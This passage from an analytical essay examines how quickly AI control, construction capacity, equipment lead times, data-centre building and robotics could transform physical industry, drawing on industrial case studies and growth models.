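Google moved from advice to direct control within about two years. Over the first nine months of direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 to around 30 percent. The earlier advice had saved around 40 percent of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The two figures may use different baselines, but smaller savings under direct control would be unsurprising given the narrower range. Approval was unusually easy for Google because it owned both the AI and the buildings and would have borne any losses from a failure itself.

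The best-documented chemical case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional software couldn't control two of the column's valves well, so operators adjusted them by hand. In August 2020 the company began a project with Yokogawa, which makes control systems. The two companies trained an AI system on a simulator, and operators then entered its suggested valve settings by hand. From 17 January to 21 February 2022 the AI controlled the valves directly. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during those 35 days nervous operators phoned their manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

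A scheduled shutdown then interrupted the test, and an improved version took over in April. ENEOS formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after it had run through winter and summer. The companies said in Yokogawa (2023) that they had seen no problems and that the column needed 40 percent less steam than under manual control to hold its liquid level. The whole project covered two valves and took about 31 months. Yokogawa sells the AI, so an independent measurement of the savings would be useful.

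In October 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). Yokogawa again began with a simulator, then introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*). Cook (2025) reports that the plant now uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 percent less power. The acid gas removal section is close to the fourth stage, but the plant as a whole is not.

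These gains are mostly savings on inputs. If steam, chemicals and power make up a fifth of a plant's costs, using 10 percent less of them lowers its costs by 2 percent. Better control can also reduce spoiled product and perhaps raise output a little, but a distillation column can't process more than its pipes and heat exchangers allow. So even if every plant adopted AI control tomorrow, total output might rise only modestly until companies built different plants.

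### Two cases that got stuck

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested Google's method at two ordinary sites, a university and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's own controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The AI used 9 percent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other, while keeping people equally comfortable. The AI was clearly good enough to be useful, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence as two field experiments, without a broad and lasting rollout. Trane may have used the AI more widely without publishing the results.

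The trials show why a success in one building is hard to repeat in another. Facility managers had to turn what they knew about running their equipment into 83 precise limits, some of which conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Cooling machines lost efficiency as dirt built up and recovered after cleaning. Much of this work would have to be repeated at every site to save around a tenth of the cooling bill. That saving may not justify an expert's time, but it could well justify using an AI agent to do the work.

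At the ETA Research Factory, a test site with a working heating network, an AI controller did well in simulation but fell short on the real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares the controller with the factory's ordinary rules.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
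|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The AI achieved an 18 percent saving in simulation but made a 4 percent loss in reality, although the simulator had predicted gas and electricity use to within about 6 percent over a two-day check. The real tests lasted only three days each and started from different conditions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Lademann and colleagues blame part of the AI's poor results on design choices that engineers could change, such as giving it no forecasts of prices or demand. The old rules took over as intended whenever temperatures left the permitted range.

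### Autonomous haul trucks

Mining has gone much further. Komatsu introduced the first commercial system for driverless haul trucks in 2008 and put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in 2026, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. Its customers' trucks have moved 11.5 billion tonnes of material, but the company doesn't report any measured gain in productivity.

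Trucks have recently spread faster than the eighteen years from first sale to 1,000 trucks might suggest. Mining Technology reports that the worldwide total for all makers rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 a year later. China accounted for 87 percent of the increase, going from 562 to 2,090, while Australia, an early adopter, went only from 927 to 1,024. The same article's forecast of nearly 5,000 by the end of 2030 would mean a sharp slowdown, since at the latest pace the total would have passed 5,000 in early 2026.

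China's mines didn't have to repeat the 16 years of development that came before, which suggests that a later adopter needs less time than the full period from first trial to wide use. Trucks are also easier to automate than chemical plants. A mine has many similar trucks, so it collects evidence quickly, and it can keep other people off the roads. A truck can usually stop if its software can't work out what to do, while stopping a chemical reactor is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

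An electricity grid can't stop at all. DeepMind once held talks with National Grid about managing Britain's energy supply, according to ITPro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*. Britain's grid operator, NESO, is working with Tapestry, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, to design how several AI and other optimisation programs would work together to balance supply and demand. The project is meant to produce designs for a future control room, not a system that runs the grid.

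### Converting an old plant or designing a new one

An owner can add AI to an existing plant without waiting for a new one, but the AI is then limited to what the plant can measure. The ETA factory's heat stores have three temperature sensors each, too few to show accurately how much heat they hold, and Lademann and colleagues say most industrial sites have fewer sensors than that. Preparing a site for AI can also bring gains that the owner could have had without it. Before Luo and colleagues ran their trials, Trane's conventional controller was retuned, which improved its performance.

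Trucks are easier to convert, since a mine can take them out of service one at a time. Freeport-McMoRan has converted a fleet of 33 at the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, according to Pitts. But a converted truck still has a driver's cab and runs on roads laid out for human drivers. Rollins says electric trucks without cabs are leading mining companies to reconsider the layout of the whole pit.

The designer of a new plant can put sensors and motorised valves wherever AI control requires them, and engineers could build much of the simulator from the design files. A new plant could also gain much more than a converted one, because its process does not have to be simple enough for people to run. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has run a factory since 2001 in which robots build other robots without human supervision. However, a new plant has no operating history, so its owner has to prove an unfamiliar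 process and an unfamiliar controller at the same time. This kind of AI control can also spread only as fast as companies build new plants.

### What better AI can shorten

The strongest counterargument is that most of the delay so far came from a shortage of engineers. Programming the controls of a mid-sized plant may take ten engineers more than a year. Koziolek and colleagues built a tool in which a language model reads the written requirements and draws the control logic. In 65 test cases it made 98.6 percent of the main connections correctly, and they estimate that it saves 94 to 96 percent of the labour. That would reduce ten engineer-years of work to about half an engineer-year.

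Those savings exclude the extensive testing that follows. The fertiliser reactor's diagram has 32 connections. If each independently had a 1.4 percent chance of being wrong, there would be a 36 percent chance of at least one error in the diagram. A control engineer would still have to find any errors. However, other AI agents could do much of the checking, and the tool used GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed.

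General-purpose models could also help with faults that nobody planned for, because they can read the manuals and diagrams that operators use. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a language model suggest a recovery plan but never carry it out directly. A separate program checks the plan against the plant's rules or tries it in a simulator. If the plan fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, and after a set number of failures the conventional safety procedure takes over. The simulator can catch mistakes that a rule check misses, such as a target temperature that the plant can't reach because its cooling is already at full power. Vyas and colleagues expect the most work to be in collecting each plant's diagrams, interlocks and operating limits in a form the model can use, and people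 still have to review whatever affects safety.

Few industrial AI agents have reached working plants. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications about agents built on language models and similar systems. Three quarters described prototypes or early validation, and only about 9 percent offered evidence of systems close to deployment. Actual use is probably wider, because companies don't publish everything they do and reviews lag behind current practice.

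The ENEOS project gives an idea of how much time better AI could save. The teams spent about 17 of its 31 months on simulation, advice and preparation before the AI first took control, and the pandemic kept them from meeting during that time. If AI agents had cut that part to two months, the project would have taken 16 months, roughly half as long. For nearly all the remaining time, the AI ran the column while the companies watched. An accurate simulator could replace some of that period too, but the ETA factory's experience is a reason to check the simulator against the real plant first.

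AI agents could analyze a plant's past records in days, since this involves hardly any waiting. The AI then has to advise operators until they have seen it handle enough ordinary and difficult shifts. The next stage, in which it controls the plant within limits, has to last through hot and cold weather and the slow wear of the equipment, unless evidence from similar plants can replace that experience. Control of a whole process must also cover start-ups and shutdowns, which may be years apart. The owner can rehearse these in a simulator as often as it likes, but has few chances to check the simulator against the real plant.

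AI is improving so quickly that a plant that approves a model after a year of testing may find that its supplier has already replaced it. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the exact version and testing every update on recorded faults before accepting it. That test may be enough to accept a better model within days if it only gives advice, but for direct control a careful owner may prefer to keep an older model that has already worked through a winter.

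## How fast plants, power and equipment can be built

An AI controller can save steam and power in an existing plant, but larger gains usually require building a different one. Much of the capital stock (the buildings, machines, vehicles and equipment in use) lasts for decades, but whether AI will take decades to change physical industry depends on how fast companies build.

### The arithmetic of replacement

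Suppose plants last 30 years and retire evenly, so one-thirtieth of today's plants close each year. In five years, five-sixths of them will still be running. If the whole stock grows at a rate g each year, the new share will be:

new share = 1 − (5/6) ÷ (1 + g)⁵

If the stock of plants stays the same size, 17 percent of it is new after five years. If it grows by 3 percent a year, 28 percent is new, and at 30 percent a year, 78 percent is new. Old plants last equally long in all three cases, so their long lives slow change only if companies also build new ones slowly.

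But for the stock to grow by 30 percent a year, construction would have to rise very abruptly. To expand the stock by 3 percent in the first year, builders must add 6.3 percent, because 3.3 percent goes to replacing closures. To expand it by 30 percent they must add 33.3 percent, more than five times as much, and they can't find five times as many cranes and electricians within a year. The table therefore adds two cases in which construction starts at the lower level and then expands.

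| What happens | New after 5 years | New after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The stock stays the same size | 17% | 33% |
| The stock grows 3% a year | 28% | 50% |
| Construction starts at the 3% case's level and expands 11% a year | 32% | 61% |
| Construction starts at the same level and expands 30% a year | 41% | 80% |
| The stock grows 30% a year from the start | 78% | 95% |

If construction expands by 30 percent a year, it takes ten years instead of five for about four-fifths of the stock to be new. That is a real delay, but much shorter than the decades claimed. At 11 percent a year, the first ten years differ only slightly from ordinary growth.

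Owners may also close plants early, but the money spent on construction is already gone, so they keep a plant running as long as sales cover fuel, wages and repairs. If an old steelworks can run for $500 a tonne, it closes only when a new one can sell steel for less than that and still recover its construction cost. AI that cuts running costs by a tenth will rarely make that possible, but a completely new process might.

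Computing equipment is replaced much faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. At that rate, even if the number of servers did not grow, five-sixths of them would be replaced within five years.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy uses commercial aviation as an example of a slow industry. He guesses that AI could address about 30 percent of what holds it back, which by Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Manufacturers would still have to build and test prototypes and set up production lines, and airlines would have to replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He calls the analysis simplistic, and it does combine very different delays. A ten-hour test flight can't be shortened, but airlines could replace their fleets sooner if factories made more aircraft each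 year. So the dispute is mostly about what stops factories and builders from producing more.

### Transformers

The lead time of a piece of equipment is the time from order to delivery, so installation comes on top. Buyers now wait up to four years for a large power transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or supply a big site. That figure comes from the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), which is based on an industry survey. Average lead times have almost doubled since 2021. Other estimates vary with transformer size and country. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* gives an American average of about 150 weeks, three times as long as in 2021. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 24 months for the largest units and more than 12 for most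 others.

Making a transformer takes up only part of the time a buyer waits for one. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that buyers usually waited 7 to 14 months for a large transformer before the pandemic. If a buyer now waits 36 months, at least 22 are probably spent waiting for a factory slot or scarce materials. Better engineering could speed up manufacturing, but a shorter queue would help the buyer more.

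Shortening the queue requires more factories, which take years to equip. An executive at Hitachi Energy, which makes transformers, said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that some of the equipment for a transformer factory takes two to four years to arrive. He also pointed to a shortage of the special steel used in transformer cores and to the time it takes to train engineers, who are needed because many transformers have to be designed for a single project. AI agents could take over much of the design work and perhaps help with the training. They could do less about the steel shortage, because making more of the steel requires another mill.

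Transformer manufacturers have responded slowly to the shortage. Rystad Energy expects factories with nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (the unit for rating transformers) of yearly capacity to open in 2026, with the largest share in the United States. Power Peak Digest reports that, according to Rystad, lead times and prices have largely stopped rising over the past year, and factories planned for 2026 to 2028 could shorten waits. If that is right, the industry took about five years to stop the shortage from getting worse. Most of this expansion did not rely on advanced AI, so five years is closer to an upper limit on the response time with AI than a forecast of it.

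### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns natural gas to drive a generator. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have received about 90 percent of orders for large gas turbines since 2015, according to Argus Media. In 2024 customers ordered turbines with about 80 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, but the three companies together could make only about 30 GW a year. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

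By August 2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract for delivery as late as 2031, according to Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that the company planned to reach a production rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At 20 GW a year, it would need almost six years to make everything under contract. With the planned expansion, it would need about four and a half. Jaffe reports that buyers wait about three years at Siemens Energy. A Mitsubishi Power executive put the wait across the industry at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

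GE Vernova's planned expansion amounts to about 11 percent a year, similar to the slower of the two construction cases in the table above. At 30 percent a year, it would be making 57 GW in 2030. The company could probably expand faster, but it has reasons for caution. Only 53 of the 116 GW were firm orders, and the other 63 GW were reserved places in the queue. In *Gas turbines the unsung kingmakers* (abhayterminal), an investor recalls what happened after the last expansion. In 2018 General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, announced a $23 billion write-down, mostly because of a power business it had bought three years earlier. Its power division had earned $4 billion in 2016 but was losing $800 million a year by 2018.

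A manufacturer may not expand during a boom because the boom may end before a new factory has paid for itself. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion, takes three years to build and earns $200 million a year at full capacity. It needs five years at full capacity to recover its cost, so the boom must last eight years from the decision to build. If customers pay half the cost in advance through non-refundable fees, the boom needs to last only five and a half years.

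The other manufacturers are expanding carefully too. Mitsubishi's finance chief said that doubling production capacity doesn't mean the company is immediately trying to double its orders, according to Jaffe. *Siemens Energy will Rendite 2030 um bis zu 10 Punkte erhöhen* (Ridder, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy plans to grow by 12 to 14 percent a year until 2030 and to raise its profit margin from 12.4 percent to between 20 and 22 percent. The company will spend an additional €9 billion on share buybacks. Some of that money could have paid for factories if managers had been sure of demand in the 2030s, though a shortage of skilled workers or parts may limit the company more than a lack of cash.

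Some of this caution seems to be fading. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), a machine-written account of remarks by chief executive Scott Strazik, says about 80 percent of the equipment for the expansion will be in place by the end of 2027. New machines then take six to 12 months to reach their planned output. Strazik also said he is not capping production at 30 GW.

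### Connections, transmission lines, mines and chip factories

A new American power plant can't deliver electricity until the grid operator has studied its effect on the network and someone has paid for any upgrades. Projects that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years since joining the grid connection queue, down from 5.5 years, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Texas is faster. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* gives an average of 2.9 years there for projects that reached construction in 2025, excluding construction time.

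Many applicants for grid connections never build anything. Projects totalling 245 GW left the American queues in the first half of 2026, after about 730 GW in 2025. Engineers may have spent months studying plants that nobody was going to build. AI agents could do these studies much faster, but they could also make applying cheaper, which would lengthen the queue unless applicants had to put down a large deposit.

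The IEA says permits are still the main cause of delay for transmission lines, particularly in rich countries. Supplies are also a growing problem, with buyers waiting two to three years for cables and more than five for the direct-current cables often used over long distances. The world built about 1.5 million kilometres of transmission lines in the past decade, so the physical work is not the main obstacle.

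Timelines vary widely, but a mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production, and a chip factory two to four years from the start of construction. A mining company has to drill and measure the ore before it can design the mine. A chip maker has to install specialised machines and adjust them until enough of the chips work. The table separates the causes of delay and gives a rough judgement of each cause's share where nobody has measured it.

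| Waiting for | Wait now | Physical work | Factory capacity | Permits and studies | Suppliers' caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years | About a year at most | Main cause | Minor | Important |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 5 years | A minor part | Main cause | Needed for the power plant, not the turbine | Important |
| US grid connection | Median 4.8 years to operation | Building the plant and any upgrades | Transformers and switches | Often the main cause | Minor |
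| Transmission line | Over 5 years for some cables alone | Moderate | Growing cause | Main cause in rich countries | Moderate |
| Mine | Often over 10 years | Large | Minor | Large | Important, because metal prices swing |
| Chip factory | Often 2 to 4 years | Large | Specialised machines | Varies by country | Important, especially for memory |

Money is most effective at overcoming suppliers' caution about expanding, because customers can pay in advance or commit to buying for ten years. It can also add factory capacity, but only after the factory's own equipment has been built and delivered. A buyer who offers more for a turbine this year mostly gets one that would have gone to someone else.

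AI works best on design, study and planning, which take up much of the time engineers spend on custom transformers and grid connections. It might also help manufacturers increase output from existing factories, for example by predicting which machine will fail next. It does little to speed up authorities' decisions on permit applications. Neither money nor AI does much to make concrete harden faster, although engineers can sometimes design buildings that use less concrete.

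### The AI build-out

Data centre construction is the best current test of whether demand can overcome these limits. Earlier in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. By the end of October, they planned to invest a combined $720 to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. By his figures, their investment in 2026 will be almost three times what it was in 2024. Some of the increase is due to higher prices, so the amount of equipment has grown by less.

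AI data centres have also grown quickly. In November 2026 the largest by power was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW in operation, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks such sites by satellite. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 946 MW. Both exceed the average power use of the city of San Diego, which is about 800 MW. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year. Some of that growth comes from better chips rather than bigger buildings, because the record measures computing capacity, not electricity.

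There are also clear signs of shortage. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The cut is only about 3 percent of planned spending, but companies already allow for known shortages in their plans, so a small cut shows only that the shortages were slightly worse than expected.

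Memory chips are also scarce, and the chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the largest makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Grid capacity is becoming a constraint too. American builders favour places like Texas because natural gas is abundant and there is less red tape, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, but data-centre connections were paused even there in August 2026.

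Much of the growth in data centres has come at the expense of other buyers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that so many turbines were going to data centres and the United States that many other customers had postponed their decisions, according to Jaffe. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay extra for faster delivery, and the company calls the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". Technology companies can easily afford such premiums. Paying $400 million more to open a data centre a year earlier is well worth it if the centre will earn $5 billion a year, but a cement works that earns $50 million a year would lose money on the same deal.

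Demand overcame the limits on individual sites but ran into the limits on total supply. The number of sites and the spending on them grew far faster than turbine output. AI companies can move ahead of other buyers in the queue, but if every industry tried to rebuild its plants at once, higher bids would mostly raise prices until new equipment factories opened.

Investors may slow the construction of data centres before equipment shortages do, by refusing to fund it. The four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after investment) over the past twelve months, 70 percent less than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them but Microsoft. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent in one day after it reported its results. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) describes investors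 losing patience as the companies borrow and sell shares to pay for data centres. The companies still expect to invest more in 2027, and Bank of America thinks the largest ones could spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

### Sites built in months

xAI's first large data centre, Colossus, is the best-known case of fast construction. Other companies told xAI that it would take 24 months, but xAI finished it in 122 days, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The building was already there, since xAI used a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. It also had an owner who could approve any expense himself and who wanted speed more than he wanted a low price.

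Larger sites take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's records, sites aiming for a gigawatt need between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction. *Data center construction trends 2025 2027*, from the satellite-data company SynMax, followed 138 American projects and found that Meta had built the fastest one. Builders there cleared the land in April 2025 and had the first structures up eight weeks later. But Meta's average across 11 projects was slower than the industry's. SynMax treats the fast design as an exception because it suits a special purpose and carries more operating risk.

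Reported building times can be misleading. *Where are all the data centers*, a critical post in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, complains that news reports call a site "operational" when only part of it is running. A company that announces an opening after six months may still need two more years to finish. The complaint doesn't refute Epoch AI's measurements, which record several milestones for each site.

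### Power generated on site

Data-centre owners can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. The owners of the largest proposed sites, which would each use several gigawatts, plan to build and run off-grid power plants, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). They then don't need the grid operator's studies or approval, but they still have to buy turbines from the same manufacturers as everybody else.

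Power equipment can take years to arrive even when the buyer pays early. GE Vernova has a contract to supply almost 8 GW of equipment for a single SoftBank site in Ohio, and SoftBank has already paid more than half the price, according to MarketBeat. The payment made the order more certain for GE Vernova, but turbine shipments won't increase much until 2028 and 2029.

Smaller turbines are an alternative. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that GE Vernova sold 61 turbines derived from aircraft engines in one quarter of 2026, compared with 52 of its large ones. A site with several small turbines can start with the first few and add the rest later. An ordinary factory could do the same, but it would usually pay more for electricity than a rival on the grid, and it has less to gain from opening early.

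### China

China routinely builds on a large scale. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, most of it solar and wind. Solar and wind produce less electricity over a year than gas plants of the same capacity, but the added capacity is still many times what GE Vernova builds in a year. China's mines have also adopted driverless trucks much faster than Australia's. In both cases, China had large domestic manufacturers and a state that wanted the projects, and few owners elsewhere have both.

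Epoch AI thinks that China and the United States can meet AI's demand for power more easily than other countries. By its estimate, 30 GW for AI would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. But a country that can build power plants quickly may still have to wait years for advanced chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It uses Huawei's own chips because American export rules keep the most advanced ones out of China.

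### War and other emergencies

Unmitigated Risk's *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* argues that physical construction is slow mainly because people have not decided that it matters. Its examples include the Golden Gate Bridge, built in about four years, the first American transcontinental railroad, built in about six, and the large drone industry that Ukraine developed during the war. When something is urgent enough, people reorganise supply chains and accept risks they would normally refuse.

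The examples support part of the argument. The Golden Gate Bridge took four years to construct, after a decade or more of planning and legal disputes. Today's projects also spend much of their time on permits, so comparing only the construction phase makes the past look faster than it was. Ukraine's drones are small and cheap enough that engineers can test a new version within days, but a country can't learn to build refineries through such quick trials.

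Wartime conversion is a better comparison for heavy industry. In 1942 American car makers switched their factories from civilian cars to weapons. They already had the buildings, machine tools and trained workers, and the government promised to buy what they made. Even so, Ford's new bomber factory at Willow Run, begun in 1941, didn't reach its peak of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Three years is very fast for such a factory, but the country achieved it by giving up new cars. Few voters would accept that in peacetime so that companies could install AI sooner.

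Unmitigated Risk adds that societies can lose the ability to build quickly, which depends on experienced organisations, industrial capacity and a willingness to take risks. Countries that have built little for a generation will therefore find it harder to speed up suddenly. The IEA expects that electricity grids alone will need 1.5 million more workers by 2030 than the roughly 8 million they have today. AI could help train them and do their paperwork, and robots might eventually do some of the physical work.

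Turbine makers are cautious about expanding partly because their boom depends heavily on a few technology companies whose investors are becoming nervous. If AI made new plants profitable in dozens of industries, equipment manufacturers would have many more customers and less reason to fear that they would all cancel at once. Waits for equipment would get longer at first, but manufacturers would have a much stronger reason to build the factories that shorten them.

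## Robots and industry that expands itself

Makers of turbines and transformers expand slowly partly because they and the companies that build their factories have to find and train workers. If robots could do this work, they could build factories that make more robots. Industry's growth would then depend on how quickly robots and factories could produce more of each other, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit it. This is a serious reply to the argument that physical plant will slow AI's economic effects, but it assumes robots far more capable than those on sale in 2026.

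Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economists' models of what such robots would do to growth and find that automating production would raise it dramatically even if research did not speed up. Today a second lathe is of little use without a second machinist, so adding machines brings less and less extra output. If machines could also do the machinist's work, doubling the number of machines would double output. Automating research alone has a less certain effect in these models.

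### How fast a stock of machines can copy itself

Let r be the share of output that goes into new machines and factories, a the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, and δ the share of capital that wears out in a year. The growth rate of the stock is then:

g = r·a − δ

Growth compounds continuously, so the stock doubles in about 0.69/g years. If, for illustration, r·a = 1.2 and δ = 0.1, then g = 1.1 and the stock doubles in about 0.63 years, or seven and a half months.

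This calculation assumes that a new factory starts work the moment someone pays for it. If construction takes a year, the factories that open today come from the output of last year's stock, which was smaller by a factor of e^(−g):

g = r·a·e^(−g) − δ

Since g is on both sides of the equation, we have to find it by trial and error. With the same inputs, g is about 0.575, and the stock doubles in 1.2 years. For a delay of T years, the exponent becomes −gT.

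*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts American fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion. The economy produces about $29 trillion a year, so its a is about 0.6. Private investment is about 18 percent of output, so r·a is only about 0.1, and most of that investment replaces what wears out. If Americans reinvested half of their output and robots did all the work, r·a would be 0.3. The table compares this case with the faster one, with δ = 0.1 in both.

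| Building delay | Doubling time if r·a = 1.2 | If r·a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 5 years | 2.8 years | 7.6 years |

The delay slows growth but doesn't limit how large the stock can become. It matters more in a fast-growing economy, and better robots can't fully make up for it. If robots were ten times as productive (r·a = 12), the stock would double in three weeks without a delay, but in four and a half months with a one-year delay.

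The formula leaves out the wait before the first robot factory opens, as well as anything machines can't make, such as land or a building permit. It gives steady growth as long as r, a and δ stay the same. Growth becomes explosive only if better technology keeps raising a.

### An estimate from American industry

The American government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that go into aluminium. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), also by Binder, uses these tables to calculate how fast all industries could grow together if robots and computers replaced every worker. Binder assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. He allows six months for buildings to come into use and one month for equipment, and he doubles the capital that mining needs because ores get poorer.

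If nobody consumed anything, output would double in nine to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories ran. With a plausible amount of consumption, it would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. Binder notes that other researchers who assume full automation, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, get similar results. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for firms adapting their methods to robots and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, also with no consumption.

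The price of robots hardly affects these results. Binder assumes a $30,000 humanoid (a roughly human-shaped robot) that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A $100,000 robot that worked 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would take more than three years. But even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the economy would double in just over two years with factories running their present hours. The results depend mainly on whether robots can do the jobs at all. Binder acknowledges this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

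Natural resources would also slow growth less than one might expect. Binder calculates that quadrupling the capital stock would use up most of the world's remaining oil, and that an economy running on solar and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of world income below 5 percent. In their model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that can't accumulate. Today the main such input is labour, which receives about two thirds of income. If robots replaced labour, only the 5 percent for natural resources would be left, and technical progress of 1 percent a year would support annual growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

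Binder measures physical output, but people might not get richer at the same pace. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines but people are still needed to produce what consumers want. If capital earns a third of the income in consumer industries and the stock of machines grows at 0.575 a year, consumption grows at only about 0.19 a year. If σ is below 1 in those industries, consumption eventually grows only as fast as people become more productive. Output of steel and electricity could therefore multiply while the cost of a nurse or a restaurant meal hardly changed.

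### The first doubling

An economy can't grow at its maximum rate straight away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest way to change this without letting consumption fall below today's level. He measures progress by energy production because it is the slowest important sector to expand. If half of output is available for investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. If only 30 percent is available and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

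These figures assume a planner who knows in advance which industries to expand and has capable robots from the first day. Real manufacturers expand more cautiously; the turbine makers, for example, plan to grow by 11 to 14 percent a year. Four years is therefore probably close to the best case with present technology. The expansion could still take less time, since robots and AI would have improved by then and companies might have built many of the machine tools in advance.

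A reader of *Part 1* objected that advanced chips might hold everything back, because they are very complex to make and have long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he conceded that his data might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The concession is important because an input can be a small share of costs and still be hard to expand, as the long waits for transformers show.

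Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That is fair for predicting when the explosion will happen. But four to seven years before the first doubling matters a lot for how fast the economy changes once such AI exists, even though it is much less than several decades.

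### Robots at work in 2026

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, and about five million are now in use, according to the *Press Releases* (2026) of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). But the 2024 total of 542,000 was 2 percent below the 2022 record, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025), so annual installations rose by less than a tenth in three years. China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54 percent of the total, according to IFR (2026). The United States installed 38,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

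Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before. The largest group, 117,000 robots, moved goods. Both kinds work mostly in places that people have arranged to suit them.

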